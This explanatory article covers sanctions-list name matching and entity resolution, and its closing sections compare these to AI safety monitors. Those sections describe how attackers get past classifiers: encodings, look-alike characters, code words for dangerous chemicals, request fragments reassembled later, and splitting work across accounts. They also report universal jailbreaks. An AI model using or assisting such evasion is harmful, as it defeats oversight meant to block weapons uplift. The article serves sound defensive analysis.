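OFAC does not recommend a threshold and tells users of its search page to choose their own, based on their assessment of the risks (OFAC 2014). The Wolfsberg Group likewise leaves the setting to each bank, and wants the bank to document its reasons and support them with testing. Many firms choose similar numbers. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, the manual for a product that screens trading partners, reports that most customers use 80 per cent. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives a default of 0.7 and suggests 0.8 or even 0.85 for users with little tolerance for false positives.

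The same score can mean different things in different products. *How the Search Algorithm Works*, from the vendor ComplyAdvantage, defines a score as the predicted probability that an analyst would escalate the match. A shared rare name can raise that score more than a shared common one, whereas Levenshtein treats rare and common names alike. OpenSanctions suggests a threshold of 0.5 for one of its older models because that model produces lower scores. A software update can also change which customers trigger alerts at the same threshold. When OFAC added its third algorithm, it advised anyone who had tested the search page to repeat the tests.

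Comparing every customer with every list entry takes a lot of computation, so OpenSanctions first runs a quick, broad search for possible matches and scores only those. If that search misses the right entry, lowering the threshold won't recover it either.

### Why the last few cases cost so much

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, 20 of whom are on a sanctions list. At a stricter threshold, the screen catches 18 of the 20 and raises 10,000 false alerts. At a looser one, it catches 19 and raises 30,000 false alerts.

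| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed customers caught | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Listed customers missed | 2 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 1% | 3% |
| True alerts | 1 in 557 | 1 in 1,580 |

Recall is the share of listed customers that the screen catches, and precision is the share of alerts that are true. The looser threshold raises recall from 90 to 95 per cent, which means catching one more listed customer. It also flags another 2 per cent of innocent customers, which gives the bank about 20,000 more false alerts to review.

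The looser threshold produces so many false alerts for each extra catch because listed customers are so rare. If 20,000 of the million customers were on the list and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch another 1,000 of them and produce about 19,600 more false alerts, or about 20 per extra catch instead of 20,000.

The rarity of true matches also makes laboratory results hard to apply to a bank. Allen and Hatfield found the usual tradeoff in fuzzy matching, with precision rising and recall falling sharply as they raised the threshold from 80 to 95. But half the pairs in their test were true matches. A method with the same error rates would have far lower precision at a bank where one customer in 50,000 is on the list.

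Whether the looser threshold is worth it depends partly on the consequences of a miss. At £8 per review, the 20,000 extra alerts would cost £160,000, the same as the Bank of Scotland penalty, so a bank that expected a penalty of that size for every miss would break even. However, most misses probably never come to light, and a penalty does not measure the harm a sanctioned person can do with a working account.

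Extra alerts help only if analysts handle the true ones correctly. In the invented example, suppose they recognise 95 per cent of true matches at the stricter threshold but only 90 per cent at the looser one, where they have three times as many alerts to review. The bank then identifies an average of 17.1 listed customers at either threshold, so the additional 20,000 reviews don't increase the number it finds. Analysts do mishandle true alerts, as the reviewer at Lloyds did.

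Other information about the customer can reduce false alerts without this sacrifice. Enigma's *OFAC Watchlist Screens* reports a vendor's test of its own product, which compares names by their overlapping three-letter sequences. Adding dates of birth cut the share of innocent records the product wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and it caught 99.97 per cent of the true matches either way. For a million customers, that would reduce false alerts from about 50,000 to about 4,000. The catch rate is probably a weaker guide to a real bank's results, since it depends on which spellings Enigma included in the test.

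### Aliases that no threshold can reach

Lowering the threshold does not help with an alias that looks nothing like the listed name. The UK government's *Consolidated List of Financial Sanctions Targets in the UK* (2025) names Vladimir Ananev, whose aliases include Darkon. Britain sanctioned him for his role in Zservers, a business it calls a key enabler of cybercrime.

Turning "Ananev" into "Darkon" takes six edits for six letters, so the Levenshtein similarity is 0. Jaro-Winkler gives 0.56, because the two names share an "a" and an "n" in roughly the same places. Any threshold low enough to connect them, such as 0.55, would also flag every Martin, because "Martin" scores 0.67 against "Darkon". If two names had no letters in common, both methods would give 0, and the only threshold that could connect them, 0, would flag every customer.

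## How entity resolution identifies the person behind the name

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same real person, company or object, using more than the name. String matching only measures how similar two pieces of text are, so it cannot connect Ananev with Darkon, but a birth date, passport number or address shared by both records might.

The distinction also matters when two names are identical. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the men have different fathers, different national identity numbers and addresses in different cities. OpenSanctions' older rule-based program still gave the two records a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

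Bank analysts already do entity resolution by hand when they review an alert, and OFAC tells them to get more information first if many of the customer's details are missing. Software can do this before an analyst sees the alert, but only if it has the data. OpenSanctions points out that two customer databases usually both have birth dates and identity numbers, while a sanctions screen may have only a name and perhaps a country.

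### Choosing which pairs to compare

A bank with 1,000,000 customers and a list of 20,000 people would need 20 billion comparisons to check every customer against every person on the list. Blocking avoids most of these comparisons. The software sorts records into blocks that share a feature and compares only records in the same block.

Suppose the software sorts records into blocks by the Soundex code of the surname. Egorov and Yegorov are two Latin spellings of one Russian surname, but their codes are E261 and Y261. The software puts the two records in different blocks and never compares them, even if every other detail matches.

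*A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measure of this loss, pair completeness, which is the share of true matches whose records have at least one block in common. It is also the highest recall the whole system can reach, which it does if the software makes no mistakes after blocking.

In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), the Canadian government statisticians Fellegi and Sunter worked out how blocking affects errors. They automatically treat every pair of records outside the blocks as a non-match. This lowers the rate of false links, because the software has fewer chances to make one. It also raises the rate of missed matches by the share of true matches that fall outside the blocks and that a full comparison would have linked or sent for review.

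A system can reduce the loss by blocking in several ways at once. If the bank's customers have about 25,000 different birth dates, an average of 40 customers share each one. Also blocking on birth date, separately from surname, would add about 800,000 comparisons for the 20,000 listed people, a tiny fraction of 20 billion. The system could then find a listed customer under any name, provided the bank and the list both have the correct birth date.

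### Adding up the evidence

Once the software has a pair to compare, it has to combine evidence that may point in different directions. Fellegi and Sunter give each field, such as surname or birth date, two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free record-linkage software Splink, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. The *m* for birth dates is low if clerks often mistype them, and the *u* for a surname is high if many people share it.

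The two probabilities determine how much weight the field adds:

Weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

Weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds that the records match. The software adds the weights together, along with a starting weight for how likely a match was before it compared any fields. This starting weight is very low because almost all pairs of records belong to different people.

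In an invented example, a customer has the same surname and birth date as a listed person but a different first name. Any given pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of one in a million | | | −19.9 |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| Forename disagrees | 0.8 | 0.02 | −2.3 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.6 |
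| Total | | | +2.2 |

A total of 2.2 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 that the customer is the listed person, or a probability of 82 per cent. The different forename lowers the total by only 2.3 units because people use nicknames and clerks make mistakes. The birth date adds the most, because only one unrelated person in 25,000 would share it.

Fellegi and Sunter classify each pair as a link, a non-link or a possible link. The user sets two thresholds, and a person reviews the pairs that score between them. Fellegi and Sunter prove that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed matches, ranking pairs by this weight leaves the fewest for manual review. An 82 per cent probability would normally justify a review at a bank. But an analyst following OFAC's steps would ordinarily end this review before reaching the birth date, because a match on the surname alone is invalid under those steps.

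The model also gives more weight to matches on rare names. If one customer in 20 had the surname in the example, as might happen with Zhang at some banks, the weight of a surname match would fall from 9.8 to 4.2. The odds would then be about 11 to 1 against the two records being the same person, even if the birth dates matched.

This model can still use fuzzy matching. Besides "agrees" and "disagrees", a name comparison can have results such as "same Soundex code" or "same opening letters", each with its own weight. A near match such as Dmitry and Dmitrii can therefore count as evidence for a link without being decisive.

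### Where the model's assumptions fail

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent. Fellegi and Sunter assume, for example, that an error in the name doesn't make an error in the address more likely, and that two unrelated people who share a surname are no more likely to share an address. Real names break this assumption because two strangers with the same Russian surname are much more likely than average to have the same Russian forename. The model therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. Fellegi and Sunter expect linkage to work anyway if the records contain enough identifying information, although the weights no longer correspond to exact probabilities.

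Deliberate disguise causes a more serious problem, because software usually estimates *m* from ordinary records. In the example, the surname agrees in 90 per cent of true matches, and a different surname has a weight of −3.3. Suppose that among sanctioned people who open accounts it agreed in only 30 per cent. A different surname would then have a weight of just −0.5, because it would be common among true matches too. A bank that used the ordinary figure would count a changed surname too heavily against a match. The bank can't easily measure the right figure, because people who disguise themselves successfully do not appear in its records as matches.

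### What happens when the birth date is missing

Fellegi and Sunter give a missing field a weight of zero. If the customer in the example had supplied no birth date, the odds of a match, 4.5 to 1 in favour, would fall to about 1 in 5,400. The bank would have no good reason to single out this customer from thousands of others with the same or a similar surname.

The next table uses the same invented values, and adds a customer whose forename also agrees.

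| Birth date | Only the surname agrees | Surname and forename agree |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 4.5 to 1 for | 870 to 1 for |
| Missing | 5,400 to 1 against | 28 to 1 against |
| Disagrees | 180,000 to 1 against | 930 to 1 against |

If the birth date is unknown, even a customer whose full name exactly matches one on a sanctions list is probably someone else, so name-only screening produces many false alerts. Someone who wants to evade it may be able to do so without a convincing false identity, by withholding the one detail that would distinguish them from everyone with a similar name.

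A false birth date lowers the odds of a match more than a blank field does, but the bank has strong evidence of deceit if it finds that the date contradicts the customer's identity documents. A blank field is easier to explain. Giving it zero weight makes sense only if fields go missing for reasons unrelated to whether the records match. If nearly every honest customer supplies a birth date, a missing one is a reason for suspicion, and the bank can insist on the date before it opens the account.

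Some identifiers are much stronger than a birth date. According to Splink, a perfect one would always match across records of the same person and never across records of different people. A passport number comes close until the person renews the passport. Ships have a number that stays with the hull when the name changes. People are harder to identify in payments, because the bank may know little more than a name for the person at the other end.

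### Adding information to the list

A bank can compare a customer's birth date only if the sanctions entry has one too. List enrichment means adding information from other sources to the official entry, such as spellings, dates, identity numbers and connections to other people or companies.

Entity resolution establishes whether entries on different lists describe the same person, so that matching entries can be combined into one profile. One government may publish a person's birth date and another the passport number, and the combined profile has both. Lloyds had not connected its two lists in this way when it missed Ovsyannikov.

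Smith and colleagues measured how incomplete the separate records are. They worked with OpenSanctions, whose analysts had compared records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. The median record had only five fields filled in, and just 13.8 per cent of records had any alias. In 82 per cent of the matching pairs, the two records came from different sources, so combining them could produce a fuller record than either publisher had alone.

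They also used 755,540 of these pairs to test matching methods. The older rule-based program found 99.4 per cent of the true matches, but only 84.5 per cent of the pairs it accepted were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, found 99.1 per cent of the true matches, and 98.8 per cent of the pairs it accepted were correct. GPT-4o improved on the older program by accepting fewer false matches. An open model small enough for a firm to run itself did nearly as well.

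These figures probably overstate performance against someone who is hiding. OpenSanctions' blocking had already removed records with no similar names, identifiers or other indexed details, so the test left out any true matches that blocking had missed. About a third of the pairs were generated automatically from other matches, and all of those were positive. Smith and colleagues explicitly exclude resistance to sanctions evasion from the test's scope.

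### Links between different companies

A list can also record links between different entities. These links matter because sanctions can cover an unlisted company through its owners. The company and its owner are separate entities, so even perfect entity resolution would not merge their records, and the bank needs a record of the ownership to connect them.

In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested how often software could find such links from ordinary company records. The data came from US government contracts, for which suppliers must report their ultimate parent company. For example, HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, but their names don't show the connection.

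Gupta separately examined the links between parents and subsidiaries whose names shared no distinctive word. Seven blocking methods, including ones that used sound, address or similarity of meaning, together proposed only 6.8 per cent of these links for comparison. The rest never reached the matching stage, so a better matching model could not have found them. Most of the links were probably genuine. Of those Gupta could check against the subsidiary lists that companies file with the US securities regulator, the lists confirmed 64.2 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent when he assigned the parents at random.

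The contractors in this data were not hiding their owners. A sanctioned owner who sets up a company under an unrelated name gives the screen no more information than these contractors did, and may also keep the ownership out of public registers. A bank can find that company only if someone has discovered and recorded who owns it.

### When a profile attracts the wrong records

A wrong link between records puts one person's details into another's profile. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, found that language models make this mistake more often as a profile grows. For 266 French companies, they asked models whether a new record belonged to the same company as a set of verified records, changing only how many verified records the models saw.

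With sixteen records instead of one, six open models wrongly accepted similarly named companies more often, by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, the increases were 24 and 22 points. The models also accepted many more true matches. Qwen2.5-32B went from recognising 18 per cent of true matches to 88 per cent, while its false matches rose from 4.5 to 37 per cent. It became only modestly better at distinguishing true matches from false ones, so most of the change came from accepting more records of both kinds.

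One wrong match also made others more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from another company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a further record from that company 55 per cent of the time, up from 31 per cent. On a sanctions list, such errors could gradually attach an innocent person's addresses and aliases to a designated person's profile. Every bank that used the list would then raise alerts on the innocent person.

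The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with its full address already identified the company. Where it did appear, Han and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to use records with known answers to choose one threshold that gave the precision they required. For five models, this raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 with no detectable loss of precision. These results suggest that large profiles are safest when they contain strong identifiers, and that firms should use records with known answers to set the threshold.

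### Matching on life stories

Many records have no identity number, but they may include where someone worked or which region they represented. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes how the organisation now uses language models to compare these details. OpenSanctions does this to combine records from different watchlists, not to screen a bank's customers.

A conventional program first proposes pairs of records with similar names and other supporting evidence. One language model acts as an analyst and decides whether the records match. Another acts as a senior reviewer, with instructions to look for reasons to distrust the decision. If they disagree, the pair goes to a person. Both models also receive written advice about the sources. For terrorist groups, this includes a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA.

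In one case, two records of a Chinese politician had the same name in Chinese characters, the same birth month and the same ethnicity. The analyst model proposed a match. The reviewer model flagged a conflict because one record described a delegate to the national legislature from Ningxia and the other a delegate from Gansu. Each delegate represents one province, so the pair went to a person for review. In another case, a conventional program gave a match score of 0.97 to two Austrian records of deputy councillors with the same job title. A language model detected that one served in the village of Schlins and the other in Schruns.

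OpenSanctions reports that the models sometimes have trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister. This error would keep two records of the same person separate, which could cause sanctions screening to miss a match.

OpenSanctions now collects material for such comparisons, including 220,000 references to Wikipedia articles and biographies from parliamentary websites. A public career is harder to withhold than a birth date. At Lloyds, for example, news coverage led the reviewer to identify Ovsyannikov as a designated person.

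However, in both of OpenSanctions' examples, a model separates records that a name match had brought together. Neither example shows a model finding a person under an unknown alias, and the models see only the pairs that the conventional program proposes. Banks also rarely have a reliable biography of a customer. Their internal notes can contain sensitive opinions, and a customer can invent a life story. OpenSanctions expects someone to eventually plant instructions to language models in an official biography, so it favours official sources and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.

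### The Federal Reserve study

Language models can also judge whether names match when no biography is available. Allen and Hatfield tested whether the models do this better than fuzzy matching. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with four strings, for a total of 2,756 comparisons: an identical copy, a variant that should match, a similar string that should not, and an unrelated string. GPT-4o wrote the variants and the similar strings in small batches, which the researchers reviewed.

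Eight language models, a larger and a smaller one each from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon, scored every pair from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the models with four standard fuzzy methods and with the weighted ratio, which calculates several fuzzy scores, discounts some and returns the highest. They averaged the results over thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95.

The larger language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio, the best of the fuzzy methods, and detected 11 per cent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 per cent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and detected about as many true matches as the larger models. The choice of threshold also mattered much less for the language models, because they gave most pairs a score near 0 or 100.

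Much of the improvement in detection did not require a language model. For every 100 true matches the language models found, the four standard fuzzy methods found an average of about 71 on the original text and 85 after normalisation. Putting the text in lower case, cleaning up punctuation and replacing a few dozen abbreviations therefore closed about half the gap. The weighted ratio brought the figure to about 90. Normalisation did little to close the gap in false positives, so the language models' advantage there is better evidence of their value.

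Language models were also far slower. The larger ones took an average of about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one customer against 20,000 names one by one would take two and a half hours.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that uses a language model only for uncertain cases. The software counts identical strings as matches and calculates the weighted ratio for all other pairs. Pairs that score below 45 count as non-matches, pairs above 98 count as matches, and those in between go to a language model. This cut the larger models' running time by 45 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. Using only the fastest of them halved the time again.

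### What the Federal Reserve study leaves out

Allen and Hatfield's test left out the names that cause banks the most trouble. It excluded people's names because OFAC's lists contain so many transliterations of them. It covered ten countries whose data they could check, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, all of which use the Latin alphabet. They acknowledge that normalisation works less well on names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common languages on OFAC's lists.

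The researchers asked GPT-4o for "subtle and plausible" variations of names, and nobody was trying to get past the screen. Most of the true matches differ in ways that a careful clerk might write the same name, such as "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellat Ins. Co." The false match for that company is "Mellot Insurance Corp.", and rejecting it counts as a correct answer for a language model.

But a sanctioned company might also change a single letter to disguise itself. If Mellot were a disguise for Mellat, the same rejection would be a false negative. The test provides only the two names, but the correct answer depends on who owns Mellot, where it operates and which bank accounts it uses. Some of the 92 per cent reduction in false positives may therefore come from dismissing exactly the kind of change an evader would make. The study is good evidence that a bank would get fewer false alerts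 about ordinary customers, but little evidence of how many disguised ones the models would catch.

Other tests suggest that the results would be worse on people's names. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 35.1 per cent of true matches when both names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5 per cent when the same names were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. In both scripts, it almost never matched names belonging to different people. Much of the problem was a badly placed threshold for declaring a match. The model still tended to score true matches above false ones, and moving the threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. To set the threshold, a bank would need correctly labelled pairs of names in each script.

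*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested personal names from the British and EU sanctions lists. The study created 1,200 fictional customers who were on the lists and 11,000 who were not, with the spellings, typing errors and birth dates that a Turkish bank might record. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and three open language models then decided, under a written policy, which to dismiss and which to send to an investigator.

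The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to the investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that dismissed an alert only if the birth dates conflicted. They wrongly dismissed between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent of the listed customers who had triggered an alert. The rule initially seemed to do no better on this measure, but Huyut traced its misses to 21 customers whose birth dates he had generated incorrectly, and without them it wrongly dismissed no listed customers.

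The three models made different errors. One treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Another treated names with typing errors or a different word order as belonging to different people. The third often described the evidence correctly but still dismissed the alert. Huyut concludes that ordinary software should compare the dates and people should review the alerts a model dismisses, because the missed matches are among them.

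### What the cheap check throws away

In Huyut's test, fuzzy matching missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers before the language models reviewed any alerts, while none of the models wrongly dismissed more than about 25. The matching found every listed customer whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 per cent of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The total missed depends on how many names of each kind Huyut included, but with any mix, a customer who triggers no alert never reaches the model.

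The same limit applies to every cascade whose first stage can discard cases:

Recall of the cascade = share of true matches that the first stage keeps × share of those that the later stages catch

If the first stage keeps 69 per cent of the cases it should and the model catches 98 per cent of those, the cascade catches 68 per cent overall. A perfect model would raise this only to 69 per cent. Anthropic's cascade also begins with a lightweight check on everything, so it too can catch no more than that check keeps.

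Allen and Hatfield's cascade declares two names different, without consulting a language model, if they score below 45 on the weighted ratio. The spelling in Ovsyannikov's passport scores at least 70 against the older list entry, so the software would have sent it to the model. Ananev and Darkon score about 33. Before anyone listed Darkon as an alias, the cascade would have declared the names different even if the model could have linked both to the same man.

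The reported lack of any loss in accuracy does not show that a lower bound of 45 is low enough to catch unrelated aliases. The researchers chose both bounds using results from their own test, in which all true matches were identical names or close variants. A bank whose customers use unrelated aliases would miss matches of a kind the test did not include. Lowering the bound to zero would keep those pairs from being discarded, but the language model would then have to examine nearly every pair, which would eliminate most of the time saved.

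Giving the first stage another way to find a match is often cheaper. Huyut added embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that software can look for names with similar patterns, including names in their original script. The first stage then found 96 per cent of Turkish spellings of Russian and other Cyrillic names, up from 90.5 per cent, but only 74 per cent for Arabic names, up from 69 per cent. To find the rest, a bank would need a recorded alias or a detail it could search without the name, such as a birth date.

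## How AI monitors deal with disguised requests and answers

Obfuscation means changing the form of content so that a monitor misreads it while the intended reader still understands it. The intended reader of a request is the AI model, and the intended reader of an answer is the user. A false pretext is a different problem because it misrepresents the user's purpose without disguising the content. For example, someone might pretend to be a vaccine researcher and ask a dangerous question in plain words that the monitor can read.

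A monitor can undo some disguises from the text alone. If a user swaps Latin letters for look-alikes, writes in another language or uses a standard encoding, anyone who knows the system used can recover the meaning. A monitor needs information from elsewhere in the conversation to undo other disguises. A user and a model may agree to call a chemical by the name of a food, or the user may scatter parts of a question through a long document for the model to assemble later. Someone who saw only the answer about food, or only one part of the question, would have no reason to object to it.

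Look-alike letters and encodings resemble spelling variants of a name, because a general rule connects the disguised form to the original. Agreed substitute words are more like an alias, because no general rule connects Darkon to Ananev, or the name of a food to the chemical it stands for.

| Disguise | What a monitor needs to undo it | Nearest equivalent in names |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or look-alike characters | A table of characters | Look-alike letters and typing errors |
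| Another language | Knowledge of the language | Transliteration or translation |
| A standard encoding | Knowledge of the encoding | A name in its original script |
| Agreed substitute words | The part of the conversation that explains them | An alias unlike the listed name |
| Fragments reassembled later | All the fragments and the instructions for joining them | One person's details spread over several records |

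A bank has more trouble with aliases than an AI monitor has with substitute words. A sanctioned person can use an alias for years without telling the bank whose it is. But a user who wants a useful answer has to explain the substitute words to the model, or give it enough clues to work them out, and a monitor can read the same explanation or clues.

### Odd characters

Before classifying text, a monitor can clean it up with the same kind of Unicode normalisation that name-matching software uses. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tried this on a small classifier for detecting hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm in Polish text. They altered the test messages with six kinds of character change, and the classifier's macro F1 score fell from 0.496 to 0.405. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 gives all five categories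 equal weight.

Cleaning the altered text raised the classifier's score by 0.069, reversing about three quarters of the drop that the alterations had caused. The alterations changed 8.7 per cent of predictions before cleaning and 3.0 per cent after it. Cleaning helped even though the classifier had already been trained on text with typing errors, look-alike letters and digits in place of letters. But the classifier also scored poorly on unaltered messages, and character changes were not its main weakness.

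*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, recommends training on raw text and cleaning only the text that the finished detector checks. Cleaning the training data for an earlier version removed the altered examples that would have taught it to cope with tampering.

Cleaning also depends on a table of look-alike characters, which someone has to keep up to date. A gap in the table can greatly reduce detection or barely affect it, depending on the classifier. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested this on fraudulent business emails. One classifier, which relied on hand-chosen features of the text, caught 93 per cent of altered emails with a full table and 51 per cent with an empty one. Another, which counted words and short phrases, caught about 99 per cent either way.

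Their length makes requests to AI models easier to screen than names. A request may contain dozens of words, and a classifier can miss several of them and still recognise the subject. The extra words also make it safer to clean the text. Removing accents from Polish turns *sąd* (court) into *sad* (orchard), but the rest of the sentence will usually make clear which one the writer meant.

### Other languages

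A monitor should not treat a foreign language as suspicious in itself, since most people who write to a model in Polish or Swahili are using their own language. But a classifier may accidentally learn to flag Swahili if most of the Swahili examples in its training data are attacks.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a free request classifier that tries to avoid this. Its training data covers 46 languages, with safe and unsafe examples balanced in each. To balance vocabulary too, the developers generated a harmless request for each harmful subcategory, on the same topic and with many of the same alarming words but a different intent, such as a journalist's question about a weapon. Averaged over seven public tests, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless requests and missed 9.5 per cent of harmful ones. These averages do not measure how well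 it works in individual languages.

Collecting examples in every language would be expensive, so some developers rely on similarities between languages. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups, picks one or two with plentiful text from each, and translates its training examples into only those 13. It relies on the underlying language model to generalize to the other 87. Banks similarly use fuzzy matching instead of listing every possible spelling of a name.

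Switching languages does not reliably get a request past a model's safeguards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. It found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English, although models are usually expected to be least safe in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Some weaknesses were specific to one subject in one language, so an average for the whole language would hide them. The study measured the models' own refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about separate monitors.

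Averages can mislead in other ways when researchers compare monitors. A monitor that flags almost nothing has very few false positives, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of monitors, highlights the best false-positive rates only among monitors that catch at least half of the unsafe content. Górski and colleagues had the opposite problem, where a program could score well by flagging everything. In one of their tests, 97 per cent of the messages concerned crime, and a program that labelled every message as crime would have scored 0.910 on micro F1, which pools all the categories. When they set their classifier's thresholds on this data, it flagged crime in every safe message they tested. They fixed this with a more balanced set of examples, but the classifier then caught fewer attacks.

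### Code words and scattered fragments

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers were a pair, one that read the request and one that read only the answer. Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week in February 2025, and several of the most successful attacks exploited this division. According to Anthropic, participants used ciphers and encodings to get past the classifier that read the answers, and replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

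*Constitutional Classifiers++* groups the classifiers' weaknesses into two types. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a harmful request into pieces, spreads them through innocent material such as a large computer program, and has the model reassemble them, so the classifier that checks requests is given what looks like code. In output obfuscation, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looks like a text about food to the classifier that checks answers.

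Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, a misuse classifier that evaluates an answer together with the request that produced it. It first evaluates the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it evaluates each new batch of text in the context of everything before it. If the user explained the code words in the request, the classifier has that explanation when it evaluates the answer.

Reading both the request and the answer also helps catch requests split into scattered fragments. The model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles a cipher, and Anthropic had already trained its classifiers to block ciphers. The attack may become visible only after the answer begins. Anthropic needed no special training for this, and gave its existing request classifier the answer to read as well.

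An exchange classifier works on one conversation. A user who splits the work across several accounts can keep the pieces out of its sight.

### Testing the exchange classifier

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack both designs. Each tester tried to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against points taken from an unguarded model's answer to the same question. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. Anthropic called a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

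Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older two-classifier system in 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, a little less than half as many per query. Four techniques got answers to all eight questions past the older system, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one technique did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

Two is a very small number on which to base a comparison. Suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5 per cent of the queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5 per cent chance of turning up there, and the expected number would be 3.7. The probability of finding two or fewer is:

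P(2 or fewer) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A difference this large in favour of the exchange classifier would therefore arise by luck about one time in four. The older system also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic doubts this affected the result much, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

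The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it addresses a known cause of failure. A classifier cannot be expected to decode a message without the key. But the new system needed 50 per cent more computing power than the old one.

### Making it cheaper

To use less compute, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10 per cent of it. Because the first classifier only escalated exchanges and did not refuse them, Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in its own collection.

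Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in this system in 569,000 queries, and none produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. So a universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty programme's testers don't find one with the time and tools they have.

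Anthropic has since automated some of this work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system's results with those from several months of bounties.

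### Reading the model's internal activity

The next saving came from work that the guarded model was already doing. As a language model processes text, it calculates a long series of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

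Probability of harm = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)

Here each *a* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations it reads. Anthropic estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

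Probes may also be harder to evade. A model has to work out what a disguised question means before it can give a useful answer. Its activations may then represent the real subject even if neither the request nor the answer names it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model into a harmful answer much more easily than they can control its internal representations. Banks have no equivalent, because they cannot inspect a sanctioned person's knowledge of which name is an alias.

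The probe has to work while the answer is still in progress, but Anthropic's training data labels each whole exchange as harmful or harmless, and many harmful exchanges begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat those openings as somewhat suspicious, since the same words also begin harmless conversations. Anthropic therefore gives the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so that an innocent opening hardly counts. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from triggering a block. Removing both the weighting and the averaging produced the worst results of any version in that comparison.

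Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used to train it. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than with a separate classifier that needs much more computing power. However, the attackers wrote their attacks before the probe existed, so none was trying to fool it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did.

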